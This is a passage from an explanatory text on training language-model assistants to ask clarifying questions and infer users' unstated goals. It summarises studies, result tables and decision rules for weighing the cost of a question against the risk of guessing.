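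ADPO also lacks the theoretical test's safeguard against confident predictions about unfamiliar answers. If the model predicts a large gap between answers unlike any it has seen labelled, ADPO accepts the prediction and trains on it. When annotators disagree, ADPO can instead request too many labels. If they split 60 to 40 on some kind of question, a model that has learned this split perfectly is only 60% sure, so ADPO keeps requesting labels for similar pairs, even though those labels cannot settle a dispute that comes from hidden context.

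### Teaching a model to ask

An assistant can uncover some hidden context by asking the user. The admissions chatbot could ask whether a student is worried about money before recommending anything. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary training discourages such questions. Annotators usually judge only the next message, and a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question that has not yet produced an answer.

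Their method judges a question by what happens afterwards:

1. For a query with several annotated answers, create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let each simulated user reply to each question, and let the model answer again after the reply.
4. Score each question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and score the direct answer in the same way. If there is a tie, prefer the direct answer.
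5. Train the model with DPO to favour the higher-scoring message.

Every conversation being compared starts from the same query, so a shift that depends only on that query would cancel.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The F1 scores here measure how well the system's answers match the annotated ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Share of queries with a question | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
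|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 100% | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by simulated outcomes | 100% | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, ranked by simulated outcomes | 56–61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The models learned to ask better questions when they were trained to look one exchange ahead. This also helped on queries with only one annotated answer, where always asking a question raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Part of this gain may come from the simulated user, which knew the right answer and could give hints. The researchers reduced this risk by counting a question as a failure if the reply contained the answer.

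Deciding when to ask was harder. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. A separate model trained to predict when to ask reached 59.0%, but using its decisions gave slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that their model avoided some questions whose replies it could not have used. Clarifying an ambiguous query doesn't always help, just as an informative answer doesn't always improve a robot's route.

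### Weighing a question against a guess

Zhang and colleagues charge nothing for a question except in a tie. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the costs into the reward:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the answer}).$$

The assistant can guess, ask a question, or answer several interpretations at once. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and β here is a penalty per word, not a rationality coefficient. If asking would raise expected accuracy by δ, the assistant should ask only when δ is greater than α.

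One of their queries concerns how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's or the women's team. If the two are equally likely and the assistant knows both figures, a guess is worth 50 points, asking is worth 100 − α, and giving both figures in m extra words is worth 100 − βm. Asking may therefore be best on a small phone screen, while a user who dislikes follow-up questions may prefer to read both figures.

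Berant and colleagues had two copies of a nine-billion-parameter model play the user and the assistant. They gave the assistant the values of α and β, generated many conversations, and found which sequence of actions earned the highest average reward across the possible meanings. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations with that sequence and repeated the process three times. The table shows how often the assistant asked a question on two test sets, AmbigQA (general factual queries) and PACIFIC (queries about financial documents).

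| Assistant | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67% | 65% | 18% | 5% |
| Trained | 40% | 26% | 43% | 21% |
| Best actions in hindsight | 36% | 20% | 43% | 16% |

With instructions alone, the same model asked clarifying questions too often in AmbigQA and too rarely on ambiguous queries in PACIFIC. In AmbigQA, it asked more as the penalty for each question rose. Training brought its rates of asking close to the best rates in hindsight, and the model learned to ask less as the penalty rose, including at penalties not used in training. It also answered more accurately on both test sets.

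Forcing the untrained model to ask a question every time raised its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA queries by only 2 points, from 14.3 to 16.3. On clear queries, it lowered accuracy from 35.6 to 31.9, before any penalty for asking. Good's theorem rules out such a loss for an agent that makes the best use of the replies, so the untrained model evidently did not make the best use of them.

Both studies allow at most one question, so they test whether to ask but not when to stop asking. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) let a simulated household robot ask several questions. A user tells it to fetch "the cup" in a home with two red cups, two green ones and a white one, and it can ask yes-or-no questions about colour, place or size. The robot's success rate rose as the researchers allowed it more questions. This task favours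 asking because the user has one object in mind and each answer can rule out some of the others.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Most requests do not come with a list of possible meanings. A person planning a cake may first ask for ingredients, then decide on vanilla for twelve people, and only later mention that it must contain no dairy. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that standard assistance games fail in such conversations because they assume a fixed goal from a known set. Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), keeps a changing list of goals in ordinary language. An earlier version, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), explains that the list is short because nobody can enumerate every goal a sentence could express.

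After each exchange, a language model adds plausible sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In the probabilistic version, it then compares pairs of sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. Each set has a win score α and a loss score β, both starting at 1, and a clear win or loss adds 2. The system treats a set as settled when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \ge 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)} \le 0.02,$$

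which are the mean and variance of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain success rate. It can act on settled goals and keep talking about the rest, for up to 30 rounds.

Three straight wins are enough to pass, with a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. Those wins come from the language model's comparisons, so the variance can fall as the model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new. The rule therefore measures how consistently the model ranks the goals on its list, not how much evidence the user has provided.

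A test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows the difference between ranking goals and thinking of them. When the list of 20 candidates included rephrasings of the right answer, the pairwise method always ranked one of them first, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When the system had to generate its own ten candidates, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as answering with no list (37%). An unlikely candidate can still win if the others are worse. The method partly guards against this by giving two equally unlikely candidates a loss each, but it cannot choose a goal that is missing from the list.

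Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, with language models playing the users and mostly judging the results. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. In a small check, human ratings agreed closely with the automated ones for shopping baskets (a correlation of 0.99) and fairly closely for household actions (0.85). Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the research, says in its profile *Humility by Design* that the work "proved" that AI systems can track uncertainty about users' goals. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or converges to the right goals.

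Changing goals also undermine the rule that error-free answers never enlarge the feasible region, because the rule assumes that the true reward stays the same. If the user drops the dairy restriction because a guest has cancelled, their earlier answer now rules out the cake they want, even though it was correct when they gave it. The assistant has to become less certain again, and a question it has already asked may be worth repeating.

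### What carries over from the robots

The arguments about indistinguishable rewards do not depend on a small or linear reward model, so they apply to answers to a prompt as much as to routes through a room. Good's theorem and the results on learning from a wrong model of the teacher are also general. Training on pooled comparisons is an example of learning from a wrong model of the teacher, because the reward model fits one set of preferences to people whose preferences differ.

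The geometric results carry over much less directly. Half-spaces, the share of a sphere that remains and the span of the feature vectors all depend on having a short list of known features. A neural network learns its own features, and many settings of its parameters can produce identical scores, so the volume of the settings that fit the feedback is a poor measure of how much the remaining rewards differ.

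The regret rule does not need a linear reward, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 sampled reward functions, a developer would need the best policy for each, which for a language model could mean 100 training runs at every check. Within one conversation, a list of possible meanings can replace the samples. The rule then uses the risk of a bad result rather than the average gain that Berant and colleagues use.

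Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user means Louisville's men's team. Asking would raise its expected accuracy by 10 points, so if the penalty for asking is 20 points, it should guess. A rule that requires 95% confidence would make it ask. If the assistant is instead 97% sure and the penalty is 2 points, it should ask, because the expected gain is 3 points, but the confidence rule would let it guess. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide for a basketball statistic. But if the user has asked the assistant to delete a file and two files fit the description, the accuracy score has to include the harm of deleting the wrong one, or the assistant will guess too readily.
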